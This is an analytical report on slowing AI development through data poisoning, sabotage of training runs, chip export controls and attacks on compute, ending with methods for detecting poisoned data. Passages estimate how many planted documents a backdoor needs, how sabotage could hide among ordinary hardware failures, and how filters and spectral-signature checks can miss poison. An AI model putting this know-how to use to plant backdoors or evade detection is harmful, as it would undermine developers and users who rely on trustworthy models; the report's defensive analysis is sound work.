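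No one has reliable figures for other routes either. Vectra AI checked surveys and analysts' reports and found no estimate of how often data poisoning occurs.

How much this silence should reassure anyone depends on the chance that a successful attack would become public. If p is the probability, before considering the silence, that an attack has succeeded, and d is the chance that the public would have heard about it, the probability given silence is

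p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 50%. A lack of public reports lowers the probability to about 9% if the public would hear of nine attacks in ten, but only to 47% if it would hear of one in ten.

For a backdoor, d is probably low. The victim may never encounter the trigger, and a company that finds a backdoor has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Outsiders can rarely check because most developers do not publish their training data. The attacker may also prefer secrecy. The absence of reports is stronger evidence that no attack has caused severe general damage, which users would notice, and that no protest group has succeeded, since such a group would want to advertise its success. Even a protest group would have to wait, because months can pass between the collection of a page and the release of a model trained on it.

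### How much planted material arrives

Developers filter the data they collect and remove duplicates before training, so much of what an attacker plants on the open web may never reach a model. This is the main reason to doubt that such poisoning is a serious threat.

This selection most weakens attacks that depend on volume. If the Pravda network's 3.6 million articles averaged 700 tokens, they would total about 2.5 billion tokens, or 0.025% of a ten-trillion-token training set. That is 25 times the share of vaccine misinformation that measurably harmed a medical model, although the propaganda covers many subjects. The sites also publish in several languages and repeat the same themes, so removing near-copies would shrink the total. A developer who recognises the source can remove all of it. TildeOpen's developers, for example, excluded websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network,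 and also filtered Russian-language text on politically sensitive topics.

This kind of loss is less of a problem for an attack that needs few documents. If one planted document in a hundred survived selection, an attacker who needed 250 would have to plant 25,000, far fewer than the Pravda network published in a month. But the planted documents would resemble each other or share a source, so a filter that caught one might catch nearly all of them.

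The argument also holds better for some developers than for others. *TildeOpen LLM* states that, to its authors' knowledge, no one had filtered propaganda in this way when training a language model. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi looked for Pravda content in Nemotron, a dataset that NVIDIA had selected for quality, and reported mixed results. DFRLab worries most about the next open-weights models, because their developers are the most likely to train on public crawls without rigorous filtering.

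## Can a training run be spoiled through its hardware or software?

Someone who can tamper with the training job itself does not have to get past the developer's data filters. But engineers already watch the job closely, because large training runs break down several times a day even without interference.

### How thousands of chips train one model

A model with hundreds of billions of weights does not fit on one chip. Developers split it across a group of chips and run many such groups at once, each with a complete copy of the model. Each group uses its own share of the training batch to calculate gradients, which indicate how the weights should change. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, so the copies stay identical.

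In this arrangement, every group has to wait for the slowest one before starting the next step, and one broken chip can stop the whole job. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that a corrupted gradient from one machine also enters the average and contaminates the update on all the others.

When a machine fails, the developer's software typically replaces it with a spare, loads the last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then.

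### Ordinary breakdowns as cover

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports how often hardware and other problems interrupted a large training run. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs, the graphics processors that do most AI computing. Over 54 days of pretraining, the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, for maintenance or changes to settings and data. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of nearly eight a day, and Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Only three stops in the 54 days needed significant manual work.

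If a saboteur made a few more machines fail, the developer might not suspect sabotage, because nobody can predict exactly how many failures to expect. *TrainMover* (2024) quotes figures from Meta of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs and 2.7 hours for Llama 3. If failures had risen in proportion to the number of chips, the Llama 3 job would have failed about every half hour, so its failure rate per chip was less than a fifth of the smaller job's. *Mycroft* (2025) cites a Microsoft report of a failure every 45 minutes, while ByteDance sees at least one a day in its clusters. Because these rates vary so much, a developer using new machines has little basis for calling a failure rate suspicious.

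The symptoms often don't reveal the cause either. In one month of large jobs at ByteDance, engineers traced 41 of 62 crashes from illegal memory access to the company's own code and the other 21 to hardware or other infrastructure. Invalid numbers in the loss can come from bad data, a bug or a faulty chip. The code also changes constantly during a run. Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 restarts that engineers had ordered over three months to change code or data, so a harmful change would have been one of many.

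ByteDance's system prioritizes fast recovery over diagnosis. Across 19 large jobs, removing a suspect machine resolved about 33% of failures, retrying resolved 23%, and undoing recent code changes resolved 9%. If the system can't identify the faulty machine, it may remove a whole group. These measures would fix some failures caused by sabotage as well as accidental ones, but the engineers might never learn whether a given failure was sabotage or an accident.

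### What more frequent failures would cost

Suppose a run loses one hour to each failure. With eight failures a day, it makes progress for 16 hours, or two thirds of the time. With 24 failures a day, one after another, it makes no progress.

Real losses are usually much smaller because a failure rarely costs an hour. If F is the number of failures a day, R the hours needed to restart, and T the hours between checkpoints, the useful share of the time is roughly

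1 − F × (R + T/2) / 24

The T/2 is there because a failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints, and the developer has to repeat the work since the last one. *FFTrainer* (2025) estimates that a large cluster loses 19% of its computing if it fails every three hours and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. That is about 34 minutes per failure, of which 15 are repeated work and 19 are presumably the restart. With 24 failures a day, the same cluster would make progress 43% of the time, or about 68% if it saved a checkpoint at every step.

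Saving a checkpoint at every step used to be too slow to be worthwhile. Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance now does this with less than 0.9% overhead, by copying the model's state into the memory of other machines while the chips are calculating. Google instead shortened the restart after a failure. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), hardware failures interrupted that model's training several times an hour, but the system continued with fewer chips and lost only tens of seconds each time, where previously it had waited ten minutes or more for healthy machines.

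The next table shows what would happen if failures tripled, as in the example. The last column assumes that failures caused all the lost time and that the loss would grow in proportion to the number of failures.

| Training run | Useful time reported | Useful time with three times the failures |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 9,600 GPUs | 97% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 93.4% | 80% |
| Llama 3, about 16,000 GPUs | just over 90% | about 70% |
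| About 100,000 GPUs, improved recovery | 80% | 40% |
| About 100,000 GPUs, ordinary recovery | 44% | none |

The last two rows use figures from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), by researchers at Meta and elsewhere. In an ordinary run on 100,000 chips, each failure stopped all of them for about ten minutes. The researchers cut this to three minutes by restarting only the group with the broken chip while the others continued. Without such software, a very large run comes close to the example in which progress stops completely.

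The developer would almost certainly notice if failures tripled, but might blame a bad batch of chips. A smaller increase is easier to hide but achieves little. If failures occur independently, chance alone would typically move Meta's total of 419 by about 20 in either direction, so 40 extra failures would be near the edge of normal variation. At the Llama 3 average of less than 17 minutes per stop, they would have delayed the 54-day run by about 11 hours.

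### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption is a hardware error that produces a wrong result without raising an alarm, so training continues with the wrong number. It usually comes from a chip with a hidden defect that appears only under certain conditions, such as heat or heavy use. Its effects show what small calculation errors do to a model, whether a defect or a saboteur causes them.

Such errors are rare on any one chip but happen regularly in a large cluster. When Google trained the first *Gemini* (2023) models, it expected one to affect training every week or two, and Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to them. For Gemini 2.5, Google repeated the 0.25% of training steps that looked suspicious, and 6% of those repeats revealed hardware corruption, or about one confirmed error in every 6,700 steps.

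*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) examines 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they made silent errors in computation. The researchers trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, using software that made healthy machines agree exactly, so any difference came from the fault. At worst, the errors changed the gradients by 5.1% of their size. The pretraining loss stayed almost identical, even though the weights drifted steadily away from those on the healthy machine.

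A faulty machine can change a model's weights without making the model worse. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to answer multiple-choice questions, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy one. Their answers differed no more than if the training examples had been reordered. But on one set of questions, the loss jumped on three of the machines. Two models recovered because the jump came midway through training. On the third machine, it came near the end, and the finished model answered every test question wrong.

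These runs were short and each ran entirely on one faulty machine, which Ma and colleagues say makes the effects more visible. In a large job, the gradients from one faulty machine would be averaged with those from many healthy ones, but an extreme enough value could still dominate the average.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) deliberately introduced errors at controlled rates while training a 60-million-parameter model for 1,000 steps. Without errors, the model's final loss was 4.30. The loss rose to 7.38 with errors in every step, 4.77 with errors in one step out of ten, and 4.33 with errors in one out of a hundred. With errors in one step out of a thousand, it stayed at 4.30.

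They then trained three sizes of model for 10,000 steps. Errors occurred about once every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps. In a second set of runs, a program checked for sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates and repeated any suspicious step.

| Model size | Loss without errors | Loss with errors | Loss with errors and repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
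| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

The unprotected models ended up where a healthy run had been 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so the errors wasted more than a third of the training on average. The check removed the damage and slowed training by about 1%. Altenbernd and colleagues call their error rates stress tests. One error in 100 steps is more than 60 times the rate that Google confirmed. The researchers also chose the kinds of error that do the most harm. However, they switched the errors off while a step was repeated, which made it easier for the check to succeed.

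A check that looks for sudden jumps in the loss may miss errors with lasting effects. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, corrupted different parts of the calculation in two small models and compared the largest change in the loss with the change that remained at the end. Some errors caused a jump that later training mostly repaired, while the errors that left the largest lasting difference barely moved the loss at first. The researchers kept training close to normal in two larger models by checking the most sensitive calculations twice and monitoring the rest, adding 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time.

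An effect can be lasting in these results and still be small. Repeated healthy runs ended with losses less than 0.0005 apart, so a difference of 0.005 would be clear in the laboratory. A developer with no healthy run for comparison could not detect that difference, but the lost ability would probably be too small to matter to them.

### Does an unpredictable run hide sabotage?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states could secretly sabotage a rival's AI project. It says that training runs are non-deterministic and their outcomes are hard to predict even without bugs, which gives cover to many cyberattacks. A non-deterministic run can produce slightly different numbers each time, even from the same data and starting weights.

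For some developers, the first half of the claim is out of date. In 2023, Google described its training system as fully deterministic. When it trained Gemini 2.5, it immediately repeated suspicious steps and compared intermediate results from each chip, which identified most faulty chips within minutes instead of many hours. After changing its code, ByteDance sometimes goes back several steps and checks that the new version reproduces the old loss exactly. A change meant to speed up training would fail that test if it altered the calculation.

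Developers can also forecast the loss curve of a large training run by fitting formulas to the loss of smaller runs. If the actual curve rises above the forecast and stays there, they have reason to investigate, and they can return to a checkpoint from before the problem began. Google reports that about 4.5% of the steps it computed for Gemini 2.5 were repeats or returns to an earlier point while engineers investigated problems with the model. Forecasts are less reliable for particular skills, so sabotage that harmed only one skill would be harder to detect.

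Lasting damage therefore has to be small or happen late in the run. In the experiments by Altenbernd and colleagues, the errors that wasted a third of the training raised the loss by at least 50 times the normal variation between runs. A developer would probably notice an increase that large by comparing the loss with a forecast, even though a forecast is less precise than a comparison with a healthy copy. The developer has less time to notice damage near the end, as the fine-tuning failure on one of the faulty machines showed. But testing the finished model would reveal a failure that obvious, and the developer would only have to repeat the last part of the run.

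Repeating a step can expose faulty hardware, because the error is unlikely to recur identically, but it would not expose a deliberate flaw in the software, which would give the same wrong result every time, on every machine. Comparing results with a trusted earlier version of the software can reveal such a flaw, unless that version contains it too. If the flaw was already present in the small test runs, it would also affect the forecast based on them, so the large run would appear to be on course.

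Sabotage that only slows the run would leave the loss curve unchanged. Meta noticed that the speed of the Llama 3 job varied by 1–2% over the day because warmer midday temperatures slowed the chips. A permanent slowdown of 2% might not stand out, but it would delay a 54-day run by only about a day.

Hendrycks and colleagues are therefore right that some interference can go unnoticed in a run, but they don't show how much. The evidence suggests that ordinary variation could conceal a delay of hours or days, or a slight loss of quality. Performance monitoring would probably catch anything larger, as Banerjee and Aarne expect, if the developer's reference results and forecasts are sound.

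### The accusation against a ByteDance intern

In October 2024, ByteDance said that an intern on its commercial technology team had maliciously interfered with model training for a research project. The company had dismissed the intern that August and informed the intern's university and industry associations.

ByteDance confirmed the interference but said that the intern had not affected its commercial projects, online services or large language models. It also said that people online had seriously exaggerated the incident by claiming that it involved more than 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars.

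In November 2024, Chinese media reported that ByteDance had sued the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. The court had agreed to hear the case, but the reports didn't cover a judgment, so they establish only what ByteDance alleged.

If ByteDance's account is accurate, the person responsible did not need a foreign intelligence service's help or access to the company's most important models. The case also shows that a developer can sometimes attribute interference to an individual. The system that Wan and colleagues described a year later keeps a permanent record of code changes. This would help trace an insider who followed the normal procedure for changing code, but would be less useful against someone who bypassed it.

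## How far does restricting chips set a developer back?

Sabotaging a training run wastes computing power that the developer already has, whereas a government that controls the supply of chips can limit how much the developer gets. The United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022, and these controls are the best available evidence of how much a chip shortage slows AI developers, whatever causes the shortage.

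### US export rules at the end of 2026

The first export controls restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. In December 2025, President Donald Trump loosened the controls by letting Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is a Hopper chip, one generation behind the Blackwell chips that China still may not buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the decision a rule in January 2026.

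US officials now consider each application to export the H200 or a similar chip to China on its merits, instead of presuming refusal. The exporter must certify that its shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

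The United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the three months to 25 October 2026, about 2% of its revenue according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. In November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping them, and gave no reason.

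By then Beijing was limiting the H200 more tightly than Washington was. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that about 600,000 of the chips were in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government, reluctant to depend on US technology, had not approved large imports. Several major internet companies had each received about 10,000. The number in storage was more than 37 times the number of chips Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model, so at least part of China's shortage was its own government's choice.

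Chinese companies have also rented computing power abroad. The controls applied to shipments, so a company that could not buy Blackwell chips could still use them in a Southeast Asian data centre (The Tech Portal, *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in*, 2026). A Commerce Department rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to close this route. Under its main test, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the US government's measure of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The test applies worldwide and counts linked data centres as one.

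The threshold is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the 16-bit precision common in training, their combined peak is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. At 40% of that peak, they could train a Chinchilla-optimal model with 70 billion parameters in about 23 days, so the threshold leaves room for serious research. But the Llama 3 cluster was more than 20 times as large, and the biggest training runs now use many more chips than that.

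The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company that meets reporting requirements. It also tightens checks on foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Foundries already had to presume that certain advanced chips were meant for data centres, and the rule removes two ways of overcoming that presumption when the designer is Chinese.

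The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Direct sales of licensed chips to China had been less than $10 billion a year. If the forecast is even roughly right, closing the rental route matters more than whether China gets the H200. Nvidia expected to lose no revenue overall, because other customers were already waiting for its newest chips. If so, the rule would leave the world's total computing power unchanged and move some of it from Chinese developers to their competitors.

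### Tracing chips after they leave the country

Export licences work only if the chips stay with the buyer named on the licence. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. It has come under scrutiny for possibly diverting chips to China illegally, according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*. Megaspeed denies diverting any.

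Reuters reported in 2025 that the US government had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI chips to catch diversion. Unlike the export rules, the trackers were supposed to stay secret from the recipient. They do not slow anybody's training, but they can show investigators where a shipment went and which company to stop supplying. A smuggler who finds a tracker can remove it.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make chip tracking routine and public. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the draft's methods as facility inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chips themselves. A trusted server can get such a signal by sending the chip a message and timing the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds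 means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but making it seem nearer would require forging the reply.

The industry disagrees about whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that they could do it. Nvidia did not confirm his account, but weeks later it announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for government audits.

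Location-tracking software works best on customers who cooperate. A smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet, which will raise suspicion but not reveal where the chip is. Tracking also doesn't show who is using a chip. A chip in Malaysia would pass a location check even if a company in China were renting it, so tracking cannot replace checks on data centres' customers.

Tracking has also given China a reason to distrust American chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about alleged hidden functions that could let outsiders locate or switch off the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any such functions.

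A hidden off switch would restrict compute far more covertly than an export ban, and would do so after the victim had come to depend on the chips. The Chinese government published no technical proof that the H20 had one, but Nvidia could not easily prove that a chip with billions of transistors had no hidden function. The suspicion can therefore persist without evidence, and it gives Chinese companies a reason to prefer domestic chips even when American ones are better.

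### Four bills in Congress

The Commerce Department issued the rules above and can change them without approval from Congress. Four bills would put parts of these rules into law or go further.

| Bill | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; give Congress more say over export rules; limit remote access by Chinese AI companies |
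| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Press allies to restrict sales and servicing of chip-making equipment for China |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give the Commerce Department authority to regulate rented computing |

The first three were already in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in November, although the White House had not endorsed them (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to include them in the final package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). They were not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the fourth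 as a response to Chinese companies renting chips abroad.

The Match Act could have the most lasting effect, because a country that makes enough advanced chips of its own no longer needs to buy, smuggle or rent them. The bill targets makers of chipmaking equipment, such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. US officials would first negotiate with the allied governments and then impose controls on the foreign companies. Legislators replaced a proposed ban on servicing restricted machines already in China with a requirement to get US permission.

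### Turning lost chips into lost time

Because AI developers' compute grows quickly, a shortage can be expressed as the time it takes to catch up. Suppose that a developer's compute would grow threefold a year without restrictions. If a restriction permanently leaves the developer with a fraction f of what it would otherwise have had, it reaches every level of compute late by

delay = ln(1/f) / ln 3 years

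If a developer's compute triples each year, a lasting cut of 50% sets the developer back by ln 2 / ln 3, or 0.63 years, which is about 7.6 months. A lasting cut of 90% causes a delay of about 2.1 years. The delay grows slowly with the size of the cut because each year of growth makes up for a threefold cut. Slower growth makes the delay longer, so if compute only doubled each year, a lasting cut of 50% would set the developer back a full year.

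A one-time loss fades much faster. If a developer loses 90% of its chips today but still receives every new chip it expected, its stock after a year will be 3 − 0.9 = 2.1 times its stock before the loss, instead of three times. The lag is ln(3/2.1) / ln 3, or about 4 months. After two years, the lag is about five weeks.

Export controls work the other way round, because they leave the developer its existing chips and reduce the supply of new ones. If a control lets through a fraction s of the expected new chips, the stock after t years is

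1 + s × (3ᵗ − 1)

times the original. The table shows how far behind schedule the developer would be in each case.

| Time since the loss or restriction | 90% of existing chips lost once | New supply halved | New supply cut by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25 months | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 8.0 months | 2.6 months | 5.2 months |
| 1 year | 3.9 months | 4.4 months | 10.0 months |
| 2 years | 1.2 months | 6.4 months | 17.6 months |
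| 3 years | 0.4 months | 7.2 months | 22.0 months |

A developer that loses 90% of its chips but keeps its suppliers will, after about 11 months, have more chips than one whose new supply has been halved. When a developer's stock is growing rapidly, most of the chips it will own in two years have not been made yet. Someone who disables a rival's chips once can delay a training run that is about to start, but would have to keep disabling chips to slow the rival for years.

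By this measure, the January limit on H200 exports is mild. If both countries used only that chip and China imported its full quota, Chinese developers would eventually be 7.6 months behind American ones in compute. The ban on Blackwell and newer chips is much stricter.

The calculation doesn't account for chips wearing out, and it treats all chips as equally useful. It also measures a lag in compute, which is not the same as a lag in what the models can do.

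### A simulation of attacks on data centres and factories

A more detailed simulation supports the conclusion about supply. It estimates how long the United States or China could delay the other's development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by physically destroying data centres and chip factories.

The simulation sets a target for "effective compute", the physical compute available multiplied by gains in software efficiency. It combines a forecast of global chip growth with estimates of each country's share, based partly on data from the research institute Epoch AI. China's share of the world's AI compute starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the time of the attack, as smuggling and rental become harder. A model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, links growth in compute to progress in software. The simulation then removes chips or factories and calculates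 how much later a country would reach the target.

Destroying 50–90% of existing chips made very little difference, because new chips soon replaced them. Destroying chip factories produced a peak delay almost ten times as long, but only when it happened early, because closer to superintelligence the defender already had most of the chips it needed. The most effective campaign destroyed 90% of existing chips, attacked the factories, and kept destroying 90% of new chips every month. Even so, no attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three years.

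The defender could also recover much of the loss by concentrating its surviving chips in one company. In the simulation, a government gave the leading company 90% of the country's remaining and future compute, to use for research instead of serving customers. This nearly cancelled the effect of a combined attack on data centres and factories. After a lighter attack on the factories alone, the leading company could end up with more compute than if nobody had attacked.

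Suppose a company has 20% of its country's compute. If the government raised that share to 90%, the company would have 4.5 times as much, equal to about 16 months of growth at a threefold annual rate. That would make up for nearly two thirds of the delay from a lasting 90% cut. But a government can do this only once, and everyone else in the country would lose access to most of the remaining chips.

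### What applies to a quiet restriction

A missing chip affects a developer's plans the same way whether it was destroyed or never delivered, so the results on replacement and concentration also apply to export controls. The controls most resemble the simulated attacks on factories. They are most effective when they start early, and they accomplish little once a rival has enough chips for what it wants to build.

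Export controls are also easier to maintain than attacks. A government can refuse licences for years, whereas destroying 90% of a nuclear power's new chips every month would mean continuous war. But controls cut supply less completely than destroying a factory does, because the target can still get chips through smugglers, use them through cloud companies, and has time to build its own industry. Most real controls are therefore likely to be less severe than the simulated 90% cuts.

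Compute can also become concentrated without an attack. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that China will respond to its chip shortage by gathering chips into clusters of 100,000 or more, so that at least one Chinese laboratory can almost match its American competitors. A restriction that halves a country's compute could then leave its best developer no worse off, while weaker developers and customers bear the loss.

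### The uncertain role of software

The three-year ceiling depends heavily on how software improves. If hardware and software each triple a developer's effective compute every year, the total grows ninefold a year. Permanently halving the developer's chips then sets the developer back ln 2 / ln 9 years, or about 3.8 months, provided that software keeps improving at the same rate.

Restricting chips may also slow software progress, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. If software progress depends entirely on a developer's own compute, a lasting halving of that compute delays the software by 7.6 months as well, and the developer reaches every level of effective compute 7.6 months late. In practice, software progress probably depends only partly on a developer's own compute. Developers can learn from published research done on other people's chips, but they still have to run experiments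 to make it work in their own models.

The simulation assumes that AI systems will eventually do the research themselves and that software will then improve at an accelerating rate, which makes it easier to compensate for lost chips. It also assumes that losing chips slows this research, since the AI systems need chips to run, but nobody has observed such a period, so the size of this effect is a guess. If software progress were slower, or depended more on large experiments, the same loss of chips would cause a longer delay than the simulation predicts.

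Two further assumptions could make the simulated delays too short. The simulation treats efficiency gains as equally useful at every scale, but some may appear only in very large training runs, which a developer short of chips cannot carry out. It also assumes that the defender keeps building data centres on schedule, though investors might refuse to pay for buildings that an enemy keeps destroying. The simulation is therefore more useful for ranking types of restriction than for predicting how long any of them would last.

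### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

Chinese companies behave as though they are short of chips. CNA reports that by the end of October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market in mainland China, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million units of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that the controls allow, with a total list price of more than $35 billion. Chinese AI companies also tried to reserve computing capacity at overseas data centres before the November rule.

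Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

A threefold price rise means a fixed budget buys a third as many chips. If that lasted and affected all of a company's purchases, it would set the company back a year at the assumed growth rate. But companies also bought chips through licensed channels or rented them, and some of the increase came from surging demand for AI in China, which would have raised prices even without controls.

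In July 2025, CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, argued that the controls would hurt China more over time, because a country with more compute can train better models, serve more users and run more of the experiments that lead to further improvements. It therefore expected the gap between American and Chinese AI to widen if technical trends continued. It did not think DeepSeek's efficient R1 model had changed this, because efficient methods still work better with more chips.

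The measured gap between American and Chinese models suggests a smaller setback than the difference in compute does. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models, most of which are open-weights, had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. At threefold annual growth, compute alone would produce a seven-month lag if American developers had slightly less than twice as much of it as Chinese ones. With China at 14% of the world's total, the United States would have about 27%, far below any plausible estimate of its share. Chinese developers therefore seem to get more capability out of each unit of compute than this calculation assumes. Distillation from American models, published research and their own efficiency gains could all contribute, but the size of the gap doesn't show how much each one does.

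Smuggling makes the effect of the controls even harder to judge. Estimates of the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 range from about 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Smuggled chips would hardly have mattered at the low end of that range, but at the high end they could have filled several clusters the size of Meta's.

Domestic chips have helped, mainly with running finished models, which frees imported chips for training. CNA describes the H200 as useful for training and still better than Chinese alternatives in some respects. In July 2026 Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could import limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should favour Chinese processors for running models. This suggests that Beijing considered Chinese chips good enough for running models but not yet for all training.

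Beijing's refusal of most of the H200s can support opposite conclusions about the controls. It may mean that Chinese developers were coping well enough to turn down 600,000 useful chips. Or the government may have accepted slower progress in the short term so that its chip industry would have customers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had long argued that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors, and Beijing appears to agree, since it has held up American chips at its own border.

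There is strong evidence that the controls made advanced computing scarcer and more expensive in China, but much weaker evidence on how far they held back Chinese models. A seven-month gap might have existed without the controls, since American companies started earlier and spent more. The gap also reflects only released models, and a company short of chips may release a good model but run fewer experiments or serve fewer customers. The November 2026 rule may provide a clearer test because it restricts the rented Blackwell chips that Chinese developers relied on for training. At the growth rate assumed here, even a 90% cut in new supply would put them only about five months behind after half a year, so the rule's effect on their models is unlikely to be measurable before late 2027.

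## How can poisoned data and poisoned models be detected?

A developer knows immediately if it cannot buy chips, but it may never find out that its training data is poisoned. To defend against poisoning, it can look for poison in the data before training, limit the influence of each document during training, or examine the finished model. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the existing defences by the same three stages.

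Souly and colleagues argue that defenders have an advantage because the developer can adapt its checks after the attacker has chosen the poisoned documents. The advantage shrinks if the attacker has already studied those checks. Forethought therefore suggests that companies might limit how many of their staff know the details of filters and audits.

### What a filter can and cannot do

Developers' existing quality filters and deduplication can catch some poison. Some quality filters reject text to which a small language model assigns a very low probability. Much of each poisoned document in the 72-model experiment was random tokens, so such a filter might have removed many of these documents if the researchers had not put them straight into the training set. It would be less useful against misinformation in fluent prose.

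If documents average 1,000 tokens, a training set of 260 billion tokens holds 260 million documents. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones discards about 260,000, a negligible loss for the developer. If an attacker has planted 250 poisoned documents, the filter has to catch 60% of them to leave 100, the number that failed to create a backdoor in the experiments. Leaving slightly more than 100 could be enough for the attack to work, because in the larger models the backdoor appeared soon after the hundredth poisoned document.

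The same filter cannot by itself prove that an attack took place. Even if it caught 99% of the poison, only about 248 of the 260,248 flagged documents would be poisoned, or roughly one in a thousand. Reading all of them at one a minute would take about 4,300 hours, or two years' work for one person. A large company could afford that, but the readers would have to be able to recognise a poisoned document. For a training set of ten trillion tokens, the filter would raise ten million false alarms, which would take one person more than 80 years to read.

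An attacker can also make filtering harder by planting more poisoned documents. To leave only 100, the filter has to catch 90% of 1,000 or 99% of 10,000, although a larger campaign is easier to notice. The target of 100 applies only to the gibberish backdoor, and a developer who doesn't know what behavior the attacker wants to plant can't tell how many poisoned documents the filter can safely miss.

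### Examples that stand out inside a network

A developer can also use a trained network to judge which examples are unusual. Tran, Li and Madry introduced the best-known method of this kind in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), which concerned image classifiers. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records its internal activations (the numbers that its nodes produce) for every example in a category. Each example then has a list of numbers, h. If h̄ is the average for the category and v is the direction in which the examples vary most, an example's score is

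score = ((h − h̄) · v)²

The defender deletes the examples with the highest scores and trains the network again.

This works because poisoned examples share a trigger, so their activations tend to lie together, away from the clean ones. Suppose that they make up a share ε of the category and that their average lies a distance Δ from the clean average. They then add ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance in that direction. For the poison to determine v, this has to exceed σ², the ordinary variance of the clean examples, which means

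Δ/σ > 1/√(ε(1 − ε))

If 5% of a category is poisoned, the averages of the poisoned and clean examples have to be about 4.6 standard deviations apart for detection to work. With 250 poisoned documents among 260 million, they would have to be about 1,000 standard deviations apart, so detection would not work.

Pretraining text also has no categories, so a developer would first have to group similar documents. If all 250 poisoned documents fell into one group of 10,000, a gap of about 6.4 standard deviations would be enough for the method to detect them. If they were spread over many groups, the method would probably miss them again.

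### Tracing a behaviour back to the data

Detection becomes much easier once the developer knows what to look for. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, a text search of the training data will find every document that contains it. A few hundred documents that pair the same odd phrase with the same odd behaviour would be far better evidence of an attack than a list of documents that a filter flagged as suspicious.

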